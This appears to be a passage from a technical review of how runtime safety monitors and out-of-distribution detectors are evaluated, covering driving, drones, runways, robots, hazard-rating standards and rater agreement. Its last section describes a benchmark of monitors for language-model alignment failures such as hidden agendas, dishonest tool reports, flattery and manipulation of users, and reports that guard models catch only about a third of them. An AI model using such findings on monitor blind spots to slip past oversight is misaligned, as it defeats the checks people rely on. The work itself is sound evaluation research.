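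The consequences of an error depend partly on the software that receives it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. An object detector checks each camera frame for the vehicle, and a tracker stores recent detections. The tracker loses the vehicle only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses then lead to a crash.

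Eight misses in a row therefore have no effect, while fourteen cause a collision. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, fourteen frames last 1.4 seconds, in which the car travels about 16 metres. An object detector that missed the vehicle in eight frames out of every nine would have an error rate of 89% but would never cause a crash in this model. One that missed the vehicle in 14 frames out of 1,000 would cause a crash if those frames were consecutive and came just before the car reached the vehicle.

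Whether an error is hazardous also depends on the surroundings. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues point out in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) that a car may fail to detect a pedestrian who is on the pavement and in no danger.

Some controllers can also recover from a mistake that makes others fail. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to predict whether a robot arm would fail its task. In one task, the robot must pick up a toy lion and then a banana. After missing the lion, a control model called ACT may fail the task, while another, π0.5, may pick up the banana and come back for the lion. A detector trained on ACT's runs had an AUROC of only 0.56 on π0.5's runs, while one trained on π0.5's runs had an AUROC of 0.94 on ACT's. The researchers suggest that the detector trained on ACT's runs may have classified recoveries as failures.

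An alarm also triggers a fallback action, which has its own risks. If the car stops in its lane for a plastic bag, the driver behind may not react in time.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues give each state of the system and its surroundings two scores. The safety reward is low for dangerous states such as a collision, and the mission reward is high when the system is making progress with its task. Adding up each reward over all the states that follow a prediction gives two totals. If z₍ₖ₎ is the state at time step k and the episode ends at step T, the totals for a prediction at step t are:

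safety return = Σ safety reward(z₍ₖ₎), for k = t + 1 to T

mission return = Σ mission reward(z₍ₖ₎), for k = t + 1 to T

A runtime monitor can change these totals because an alarm changes what the system does next. Three averages over a set of test episodes measure its effect:

- Safety gain is the average of (safety return with the monitor − safety return without it).
- Residual hazard is the average of (safety return with a perfect model − safety return with the monitor).
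- Availability cost is the average of (mission return without the monitor − mission return with it).

The following table applies them to five made-up episodes. A serious crash has a safety return of −1, a minor one −0.5 and a safe trip 0. Safety analysts would normally set these weights, which are judgements about severity. The mission return is the share of the route the car completes, and every alarm makes the car stop and end its trip.

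| Episode | Alarm? | Safety return without monitor | Safety return with monitor | Mission return without monitor | Mission return with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder across the lane | Yes | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Plastic bag | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tow rope between two cars | No | −1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tandem bicycle | Yes | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary traffic | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

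The monitor prevents the crash with the ladder. It also causes a minor crash, because the car stops for the tandem and a van hits it from behind. The safety gain is (1 − 0.5)/5 = 0.1. With a perfect model, all five trips would be safe, so the residual hazard is (1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.3. The availability cost is (0.5 + 0.7)/5 = 0.24.

Error labels would make this monitor look much better. The classifier has no correct class for the ladder, the bag, the rope or the tandem, so it is wrong in those four episodes. The monitor flags three of them. If each caught error counts as 1, the safety gain is 3/5 = 0.6, the residual hazard is 0.2 and the availability cost is 0.

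Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor, which is 0.4 in the first calculation. This sum must be the same for every monitor tested on the same episodes, so readers can use it to check published results. Residual hazard excludes crashes that would happen even with perfect perception, such as when a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop.

### Fifty-three pedestrian encounters

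Guerin and colleagues compared error labels with accident labels in CARLA, a driving simulator. In their scenario, a car drives along a city road until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its object detector detects a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The researchers added twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and missing rows of pixels, most at several intensities. This gave 53 simulations of 220 time steps each.

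The monitor raised an alarm if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. An alarm stopped the car at once and ended the episode. The researchers scored the same monitor in two ways:

| Label | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accident in the simulation | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

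The monitor removes 76% of the hazard and little of the car's driving time under the error label, but half the hazard and 80% of the driving time under the accident label.

The availability cost rises so much because a single false alarm ends the trip. Under the error label, the availability cost of 0.065 means that 6.5% of frames had a false alarm. If false alarms occurred independently, the car would stop permanently after about 15 of the 220 steps on average. The measured loss of driving time is a little smaller than this implies, probably because false alarms cluster in some simulations.

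The figures also depend on a simplified fallback, in which the car stops from one frame to the next. A real car can't stop that quickly, so the test may overstate the monitor's benefit. A real car could also drive on after a false alarm, which would make the alarm less disruptive.

The safety result is based on very few accidents. Without the monitor, 8 of the 53 simulations (about 15%) ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented 4 of these. A 95% confidence interval for the share it prevents runs from about 22% to 78%. The result also doesn't show that the monitor detected danger, because a car that is stationary most of the time will avoid some accidents by chance. The test needed a comparison with a monitor that stops the car at random.

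### The same alarms under two labels

Salvi and colleagues did include a random monitor. They ran an object detector on dashcam images and trained several monitors to predict its misses from conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. They scored each monitor on all missed objects and then only on hazardous misses, meaning those in a region ahead of the car where a stopped vehicle would be. The table shows three of the monitors, including the researchers' own, which uses fuzzy rules (if-then rules that an input can match to a degree).

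| Monitor | Safety gain, any miss | Availability cost, any miss | Safety gain, hazardous miss | Availability cost, hazardous miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

In this scoring, safety gain plus availability cost equals the share of images with an alarm. For naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, that share is 39% in both tests, so its alarms probably stayed the same and only the label changed. Almost half of those alarms were correct when any miss counted, but only about one in 180 flagged a hazardous miss.

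The fuzzy monitor had a safety gain of 0, so it caught none of the hazardous misses. The researchers still present it as the best compromise because it rarely interrupts the car. The published rates imply only about 13 hazardous misses in the test, so the comparison is weak for every monitor.

Safety gain plus residual hazard for hazardous misses should be the same for naive Bayes and the fuzzy monitor, but it is 0.0057 for the first and 0.0050 for the second, probably because the researchers divided by different numbers of images. The results for their neural-network monitor are harder to explain, because its alarm rate is 8% in one test and 77% in the other. Changing the label can't change how many alarms a monitor raises, so these two results must come from different versions or settings.

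Even the hazardous-miss label is based on an assumed outcome. The dataset consists of separate images, so the researchers could not observe whether the car would have crashed and assumed that it always would.

### When rejecting a good option causes harm

In the second system-level test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone has lost track of its position over a city and must land. A model labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree, low vegetation and so on. The drone then looks for circular areas that contain no road or building and picks the least hazardous. A monitor re-examines each candidate area at higher resolution and rejects any in which it finds a forbidden pixel. If no candidate is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

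The researchers used 70 aerial images and five altered versions of each, 420 in all. With error labels, which record whether the monitor rejects unsafe candidates, the safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard 0.195. They then scored the place where the drone would land, from 0 for a site with any road or building to 1 for the safest ground. On this measure, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212. They reported no availability cost because in an emergency the drone has no mission left to complete.

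The drop from 0.805 to 0.108 exaggerates the difference, because the two scales have different totals. The error-label figures add up to 1, so they appear to be shares of the total hazard. Measured the same way, the monitor removed 34% (0.108/0.320) of the hazard at the landing site, compared with 81% under the error label.

The rest of the difference comes from false alarms. If the monitor rejects the only safe site, a lawn, because it mistakes a shadow there for a road, the drone may come down by parachute on a real road. The error label leaves this out because it covers only unsafe candidates that the monitor accepts. Outcome labels give such an image a negative safety gain. A monitor for an emergency system may therefore need a higher threshold than one for a car that can pull over safely.

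### The operational design domain as a monitor

The monitors described so far check the images or the model's output for problems. A system can also check whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was built for. Engineers first used the term for automated driving, where an ODD may specify road types, regions, speeds and weather. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has since adapted it for machine-learning components in aircraft.

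ISO 34503 gives guidelines for writing an ODD as lists of included and excluded conditions. Salvi and colleagues follow it in an example ODD. Their example includes city streets and highways at any time of day, but excludes clear nights on city streets when image brightness, contrast and sharpness match a known bad combination.

An ODD monitor checks such conditions while the system runs, often with sensors other than the camera. Its rules are explicit, so engineers can verify them more easily than a score from inside a neural network. But leaving the ODD doesn't necessarily cause harm, and many failures happen inside it.

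The runway study by Dario and colleagues, from April 2026, shows how hard it can be to turn an ODD into a monitor. Its ODD has four conditions:

1. The runway has distinctive markings.
2. The aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. The cone covers distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, with limits on the angle of approach and on how far the aircraft may roll, pitch and turn.
3. The whole runway is visible.
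4. It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other bad weather.

The monitor checks only the cone, because the dataset records the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather. Even by this partial check, 36% of the images supplied for training were outside the ODD, and the researchers removed them.

They then tested the ODD monitor together with their image-based OOD monitor and their out-of-model-scope monitor, which the table lists as "model-error". The runway model was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

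| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Model-error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| ODD and model-error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| OOD and model-error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

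Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since each one added to the safety gain. Together, the three catch 48% of the errors, but they also reject 39% of the images that the model gets right. The last column shows that the ODD and OOD monitors catch hardly more errors than random rejection would, while the model-error monitor catches almost twice as many. The researchers conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

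The OOD monitor was more useful on images the researchers had deliberately corrupted. With the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected all of them, while the model-error monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. But the OOD monitor rejected images at the same rate at the lowest noise level, where the model was still right on 68% of the images.

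These figures describe errors on single images, not landings, despite the names of the metrics. An aircraft might ignore one bad image if the next is good, or abandon the approach after a single rejection. The researchers didn't simulate either response. The test may also understate the value of the ODD monitor, because an aircraft outside the landing cone can be in danger even when the model finds the runway correctly.

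### How early an alarm must come

An outcome label also needs a time limit. In the pedestrian test, a crash lowers the safety return of every earlier prediction, including those made long before the pedestrian appeared. This works for comparing whole simulations, but a test of individual alarms has to specify which moments before a crash count as hazardous.

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give a detailed procedure. They ran three driving networks on three simulated tracks in eight conditions, including normal weather, rain, snow, fog and changing daylight, for a total of 72 simulations. The simulator recorded whenever the car hit something or left the road. At 10 to 12 frames a second, the labels for a crash at frame 1,000 would be as follows:

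| Frames | Label | Effect of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 890–919 | Normal | Counts as a false alarm |
| 920–949 | Anomalous | Counts as a correct prediction |
| 950–999 | Reaction period | Not scored, because it comes too late |
| 1,001–1,060 | Healing period | Not scored, because the car is recovering |

An alarm therefore has to come roughly 4 to 8 seconds before the crash. The detector, SelfOracle, trains a network to reconstruct images of normal driving and raises an alarm when its reconstruction error is high. It is an OOD detector, but the test scores it on crashes and off-road episodes. Its best version caught 77% of the anomalous windows. It raised false alarms in 12% of the other windows under changed conditions and in 4.6% under normal ones. At three seconds a window, the 4.6% rate is about one false alarm a minute. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a 1% false-alarm rate,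 which doesn't match its results table.

Performance fell only slightly when warnings had to come about six seconds before a crash. The researchers advise caution about this result because they made the weather worsen gradually, so the images already looked unusual long before a crash. The detector may have recognised heavy rain without identifying which moments in the rain were dangerous.

The right reaction period depends on the fallback. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared takes 2.3 seconds to stop, so an alarm three seconds before a collision could be early enough. If the fallback is to hand control to a driver who needs five seconds to take over, the same alarm is too late. Testers should therefore base the reaction period on the measured time of the fallback and report how the results change for shorter and longer periods.

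### Outcome labels for robots

Recent robot studies differ in which moments they label as failure. *Foresight* labels each run by whether it ends in failure, and training gives every moment in a failed run that same label, even before anything has gone wrong. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels each moment separately and starts the failure at the first moment without meaningful progress.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, give earlier alarms more credit. A correct alarm 30% of the way through the maximum run time earns 0.7 points, and one at the very end earns almost nothing. The final score averages this credit over all failed runs, then averages the result with the share of successful runs that trigger no alarm. A detector would score 0.5 by raising an alarm at the start of every run or by never raising one. Their method, FIPER,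 scored 0.65. They chose some settings for FIPER and its rivals based on scores on the same tasks, so all the results may be somewhat optimistic.

The test also includes harmless unfamiliar situations, because the robots sometimes succeeded with blocks of a new size or a rope in a new position. A detector that measured only distance from familiar observations raised an alarm on 76% of successful runs. FIPER raises an alarm only when a run of unfamiliar observations coincides with high uncertainty in the robot's controller about its next actions. It caught 91% of failures and raised an alarm on 35% of successful runs. When either sign was enough to raise an alarm, with the same thresholds, it caught every failure but raised an alarm on 95% of successful runs. Unfamiliarity was therefore useful evidence of failure only in combination with the controller's uncertainty.

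*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector built on a world model, a network that learns how the camera view normally changes in response to the robot's movements. Three annotators marked when the failure began in half of the failed runs. The researchers had caused the other half on purpose in simulation, and those runs kept their original labels. An alarm counted only if it came at or after the marked start. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms on 2 of 80 successful ones. When the score was the same world model's prediction error, it caught only 19.7% of the failed runs, and when the score was the model's uncertainty, it caught 4.1%.

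The delay averaged 0.98 seconds and ranged from under 0.1 seconds when blood covered the camera to 3.44 seconds when the task began from an unusual position. The method therefore detects failures that have already begun. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges that its own monitor has the same limit. A one-second delay may be acceptable if the robot has dropped a needle but not if it is pulling on tissue. Huang and colleagues replayed recorded runs and didn't test whether the robot could recover after an alarm.

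### Why simulations should come in pairs

A recording of a trip without alarms can't show whether an alarm would have prevented a crash or, on a safe trip, caused one. Stocco and Calzana also scored recordings, and assumed that a timely alarm would let the car recover.

To measure the effect of an alarm, a tester needs to run the same situation twice, once with the monitor and once without it. Guerin and colleagues did this in the pedestrian test, because a simulator can recreate the same starting conditions exactly. Each pair has one of four results:

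| | Safe with monitor | Crash with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash without monitor** | Monitor prevents a crash | Monitor doesn't help |
| **Safe without monitor** | Monitor makes no difference to safety | Monitor causes a crash |

If 10 of 100 trips end in a crash without the monitor and 6 with it, the monitor may have prevented 4 crashes and caused none, or prevented 8 and caused 4. The totals are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing each trip with and without the monitor. An engineer who finds four new crashes this way can look at what the fallback did and perhaps fix it.

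Pairing can also make the result more precise. For a fall of 4 percentage points in the crash rate, the standard error would be 3.8 points with separate sets of 100 trips. It would be 2.0 points with 100 pairs in which the monitor prevents 4 crashes and causes none.

The two runs in a pair should have identical traffic, weather and random events until the first alarm. After that, they will differ because other drivers react when the car brakes. A tester should repeat each pair with several random continuations. If the simulated drivers behind the car don't react realistically, the simulation will miss the rear-end collisions that false alarms can cause.

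### Hazards missing from the simulator

A simulator contains only the hazards that its designers thought to include. This is a serious objection to testing OOD detectors in one, because they are meant to catch things nobody foresaw. Stocco and Calzana added only darkness, rain, snow and fog, so their tests did not include unexpected objects, such as a ladder falling onto the track. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations, all of the same pedestrian encounter with different image faults.

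The surgical-robot study gives some evidence of how much this matters. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of its 320 failures, for example by making the gripper open or blurring the camera. The other 90 arose naturally from the robot's own mistakes. The detector caught 98.7% of the deliberate failures but 87.8% of the natural ones, so it missed natural failures about nine times as often. The natural failures may also have been of types that were harder to detect, but a test with only deliberate failures would have overstated the detector's performance.

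Simulated images can also look unfamiliar to a detector trained on real ones, so its false-alarm rate in a simulator may differ from its rate on the road. To avoid this mismatch, Dario and colleagues trained their runway model on synthetic images and left real footage out of their tests.

The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. A monitor that prevents every simulated crash may still miss a hazard that the simulator lacks. But if a monitor stops the car for most of its trip, or fails to prevent crashes in ordinary fog, it has a real problem unless the simulator is unrealistic, and adding hazards to the simulator won't fix it.

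Developers can reduce the gap by recreating real accidents and near misses in the simulator, or by having a separate team add hazards that the monitor's designers haven't seen. They can also run the monitor in real vehicles, where it records alarms but doesn't act on them. This would measure how often the monitor raises an alarm on real roads, and paired simulations would estimate what would happen if the car responded.

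## Labels from safety analysis, human observers and written rules

A simulator can record that a car hit a van, but a person has to decide how bad that crash is compared with hitting a pedestrian. Safety engineers make such judgements before anyone builds the car. Some tests instead use judgements from people who watch recordings, or from written rules.

### How engineers list and rate hazards

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the system's specification or performance is inadequate. For example, ISO 21448 applies to a vision system that works as built but never learned to recognize ladders. The rating scheme below comes from ISO 26262, but a test can use its scales for either kind of hazard.

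In a study for the US road-safety regulator, the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center applied ISO 26262 to a lane-keeping system and to the steering and brakes that such a system relies on. The analysts combined every function of each system with seven guidewords, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "not requested", and asked what the vehicle would do. For automatic braking, "loss of function" means the car drives into a ladder, and "not requested" means it brakes for no reason with a van close behind. A second method starts from the commands a controller can give and identifies the circumstances in which each would be unsafe.

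The analysts then rated each hazard in a range of driving situations, 48 for lane centring and 201 for the brakes. Each rating combines three scales:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
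| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure refers to the driving situation, not to the failure. The three classes together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the safety requirements are. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) derives the level by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. When all three classes are 1 or higher, this rule matches every entry in the standard's lookup table.

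Like the error label, a hazard rating depends on the system as well as on the object. Suppose engineers rate a ladder on a motorway as S3 and E2. If an attentive driver could normally steer around it, controllability is C2 and the total is 7, which gives ASIL A. In a car with no steering wheel, controllability is C3 and the hazard becomes ASIL B. The standard gives no clear guidance for such cars, so the Volpe analysts assumed C3 for all of them. For cars that drive themselves under a driver's supervision, they rated each hazard twice, once with an attentive driver and once with a distracted one.

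### From a rating to a weight in a test

Most tests count every missed hazard equally. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Machine learning already accounts for exposure, because common situations appear more often in the data, but developers have to add severity. They can give severe cases a larger weight or include more of them.

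If wᵢ is the weight of hazard i, and dᵢ is 1 if the detector flags it and 0 otherwise, then

weighted detection rate = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The same weights work for AUROC. For each hazardous input, the evaluator finds the share of benign inputs that score lower, then takes the weighted average of those shares.

The ISO classes put injuries in order without saying how much worse one class is than the next. The choice of numbers can therefore decide which detector wins, as in this made-up test of 100 hazards:

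| Severity | Hazards | Caught by detector A | Caught by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 60 | 20 | 48 |
| S2 | 30 | 15 | 21 |
| S3 | 10 | 9 | 3 |

Without severity weights, detector A catches 44% and detector B catches 72%. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, A scores 51% and B scores 66%. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, A scores 79% and B scores 41%, so A leads. Publishing the detection rate for each severity class lets readers apply their own weights.

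Using the ASIL itself as a weight causes two further problems. First, ASIL already includes exposure, so the weighting counts exposure twice if hazards appear in the test data as often as they occur on the road. Second, the standard assigns each hazard its worst rating from any driving situation. If a test did the same, failing to brake for a cardboard box in a car park would weigh as much as failing to brake for a child. The evaluator should instead use the rating for the situation in each image.

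False alarms need severity ratings too. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some types of unwanted braking as examples of ASIL D, the highest hazard class, and the loss of a front or rear camera as only ASIL B. A detector that makes the car brake hard for a plastic bag could therefore create an ASIL D hazard.

Some researchers calculate weights from the motion of the objects instead of asking experts. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a falsely detected object by how much speed the car would lose, and a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to replace tests of the whole system.

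*EPSM* (2025) combines a criticality score, based partly on the time until two paths cross, with the severity of a possible collision. It surrounds each pedestrian with a critical zone whose diameter is eight times the pedestrian's speed, so someone walking at 1.5 metres per second has a zone 12 metres across. Such formulas are quick to compute and produce the same result for everyone who uses them, but engineers still chose the factor of eight and the thresholds.

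### Hazards marked by observers

Observers can label recordings of events that no engineer listed. For *COOOL*, the set of more than 200 dashcam videos, undergraduates and local high-school students drew boxes around objects of interest in every frame and marked which were hazards. Graduate students and professors supervised them. The videos contain over 100,000 annotations of vehicles and 40,000 of animals. The paper gives examples of hazards, such as plastic bags, but no rule for telling a hazard from a harmless object.

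The annotators also tagged how the vehicle moved and what the driver decided to do. The benchmark uses these labels in three tasks:

- Decide for each frame whether the driver has begun to react. The score is the share of frames that the system gets right.
- Pick out the hazardous objects. The score is the number of correct picks divided by the number of true hazards or the number of picks, whichever is larger.
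- Name the hazard. The system's description has to contain the correct class label, and extra guesses again lower the score.

The overall result is the average of the three scores. Without the penalty for extra guesses, a system could get full marks by picking every object. With the penalty, a system that picks all three objects when only one is a hazard scores 1/3. The organisers supply the boxes with the video, so the test doesn't measure whether a system would detect the object.

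*Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024) describes the entry that came second among 32 teams. Every video contains a hazard, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on uneventful trips. Drivers react fairly early in most videos, so a system that always answered "the driver has reacted" was right on 68.8% of the frames in the final test, compared with 58.4% for the organisers' baseline. The team's best method, which measured movement in the image and changes in object size, reached 82.9%.

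For the second task, the team had an image classifier label each object and treated anything outside a short list of ordinary traffic as a hazard. The list included "tank" and "cloud" because the classifier often gave those labels to small or distant vehicles. Treating every object as a hazard scored 0.355, and the filter raised this to 0.535. The filter selects unusual objects, whether or not they are dangerous. It probably helped because the organisers had chosen videos of rare hazards, in which the unusual objects were often the dangerous ones. A method could therefore score well on such a test by detecting novelty alone.

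*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up that fixes part of this problem. It combines *COOOL* with two other collections, about 700 videos in total, and labels each clip as a hazard, an accident or no incident. Other labels give the severity of any crash, the time until the hazard, who was involved and where the driver was looking. Four teams of people described the events, and people checked further descriptions written by AI models. Entrants had to produce a written report for each hazard or accident and none for clips without an incident.

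The clips without an incident make it possible to count false alarms. They test an OOD detector best if they include strange but harmless events, such as a bag blowing past the car, because ordinary traffic is much less likely to trigger a false alarm.

### Driver reactions as ground truth

A driver's reaction is appealing as a hazard label because the driver was present and at risk. It is also cheap to collect, since a car can record braking and steering without annotators.

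People brake for harmless things. If labels were based on drivers' reactions, a plastic bag would be labeled a hazard whenever a driver swerved for it. Drivers also overlook real hazards. If a driver hits a tow rope without having seen it, they don't react before the crash, so the approach would be labeled safe.

A driver's reaction doesn't show what caused it either. In *COOOL*, between 1 and 18 potential hazards are in view when the driver reacts, most often three. The driver may also be slowing for a red light. Someone still has to watch the video and decide which object mattered.

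Reactions also come late. Suppose a ladder becomes visible four seconds into a ten-second clip, and the driver brakes 1.5 seconds later. If the label starts with the braking, a detector that flags the ladder immediately is scored as wrong for 15% of the clip, while one that flags it only when the driver brakes gets a perfect score.

Driver assistance can lengthen this delay. The Volpe researchers cite simulator studies in which drivers who had been using automation for less than an hour took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than when driving manually. At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. Reactions collected from partly automated cars could therefore be worse labels than those from older dashcam videos.

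Reactions are more useful for finding cases to review. If a driver brakes hard where annotators marked no hazard, the annotators may have missed one. If a driver carries on safely past a marked hazard, it may have been harmless or the driver may have been lucky.

### Obstruction and novelty

Observers can label what is in the way instead of judging what is dangerous. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) provides separate tests for novelty and obstruction. Both have pixel-level labels, and at least three people reviewed each image.

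The novelty test has 100 images. An object anywhere in the image counts as an anomaly if it doesn't fit any of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes. The obstruction test has 327 images and covers only the road. Annotators label every object surrounded by road surface as an obstacle, whether or not its class is familiar. They label the drivable surface as free of obstacles even where a patch of it looks different from the rest, so a detector should accept an unfamiliar but harmless patch of tarmac.

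The choice of images weakens this separation, because the obstacles Chan and colleagues chose, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, are all anomalies as well. The obstruction test therefore has no familiar hazards, such as a pedestrian in the lane, and a detector that responds only to novel objects could still find every obstacle. A stuffed toy also counts the same as a tree stump, although hitting the stump would be much worse.

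*DriveOSS* (2026), a set of laser scans of roads, divides unfamiliar objects into two groups by position. It follows *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) in defining an anomaly as an unknown obstacle that could cause a collision or block the way. Anything outside the 19 known classes is an "outlier" if it lies on or right beside the road surface. Permanent fixtures away from the road, such as benches and bus shelters, are "other objects".

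Researchers can then calculate an AUROC for hazardous against benign objects, treating the outliers as hazardous. A detector could score well just by locating the road, so the result would need careful interpretation. The rule also leaves out what an object is made of. The outliers include wooden boards and fallen signs but also foam blocks and cardboard boxes. Two annotators could apply the rule identically and still mark a harmless piece of foam as a hazard.

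### How far raters agree

When the rule requires more judgement, agreement varies widely. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard ratings from real car projects, all for one malfunction in which the car applies unrequested drive force. After a calibration exercise, two safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The 90% may overstate how often engineers would agree when rating from scratch, because both reviewers were checking ratings from earlier workshops.

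Raters without such shared definitions agree much less. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps developers foresee harms from AI applications, three raters judged each of 895 possible harms on a four-point scale. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood. The raters only had to say how far they agreed that a harm was "severe" or "likely to happen", so they may have understood the words differently.

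Expert labels can also be unreliable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate AI replies to people seeking mental-health support. For the severity of potential harm, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.19, where 1 would mean that the ratings differed only because the replies did. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised this to 0.41. Reaching 0.8 would take about 18 experts, according to the standard formula for averaged ratings.

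Even 18 experts might not produce a meaningful label. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and they disagreed systematically because they held different views about what an AI system should do for such people. Averaging their labels would hide that dispute. A benchmark can instead keep every rater's label, calculate the AUROC for hazardous against benign inputs separately for each rater, and report how much it varies between raters.

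*COOOL* reports no figure for agreement among its annotators. Having a second group mark some of the videos without seeing the first group's labels would show whether annotators agree about plastic bags.

Language models are not yet a reliable substitute for human raters. Wu and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-5.5, to rate the hazards in *SAFARI*. The best reached a macro-F1 score of 0.261 for the ASIL, where 1 is perfect and every class counts equally. The models were worst at judging controllability. When they were asked to reason step by step, the share of ASIL A, B and C hazards that they rated as needing no ASIL rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. A test that used those ratings as weights would give zero weight to many real hazards.

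### Written rules for language models

A language model can do harm without any physical object being involved, so a test of its monitor needs a definition of bad behaviour. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, published in May 2026, introduced the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. An alignment failure here means that the model acts against its user's interests or its developer's intentions.

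Commercial guard models have already seen many kinds of failure in training, so testers can't easily find one that is new to them. MOOD avoided this problem by training its own guard models on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations. One language model wrote replies with a requested level of harmful intent, and a second scored how harmful the replies actually were. MOOD used that score to divide the conversations into safe and unsafe.

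The seven test sets each cover a kind of failure left out of this training set. Four have unusual prompts. Of these, one has disguised requests, two have assistants that are dishonest about their use of software tools, and one has code with security flaws. The other three have ordinary prompts but unusual replies, which show a hidden agenda, extreme flattery or attempts to control the user.

To check that the failures were absent from training, the researchers wrote rules for each kind and joined them with "and" or "or". A language model judge answered yes or no to each rule, then combined the answers. In samples of the seven test sets, 92.8% to 100% of conversations matched the rules. In the guard models' training data, 0.3% to 7.8% matched, and the researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judge. The 7.8% was for attempts to control the user, which was also the kind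 of failure the guard model caught most often. If some of those matches were real, this failure was not entirely new to the guard model.

The rules define what is unusual about each set, which isn't always harmful. One rule for software tools accepts any conversation in which a tool returns an error, even if the assistant reports the error honestly. The rule for flattery is based only on tone. These rules work for checking whether a failure appeared in training, but as hazard labels they would mark some harmless conversations as dangerous.

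One conversation that the judge rejected from the flattery set is a plain answer to someone looking for a recipe. The researchers present it as a case the rules miss, but it looks more like a mistake in the test set. A monitor that correctly lets it pass would lose a point.

### What the OOD detectors added

The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations. They also included one benign shift, 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The table shows results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model. The last column compares the hidden failures with the Swahili conversations, using each alarm as a yes-or-no score.

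| Monitor | Hidden failures caught (%) | False alarms on Swahili (%) | AUROC, hazardous against benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 31.3 | 0.0 | 0.66 |
| Guard and perplexity | 36.3 | 10.9 | 0.63 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 38.1 | 98.4 | 0.20 |
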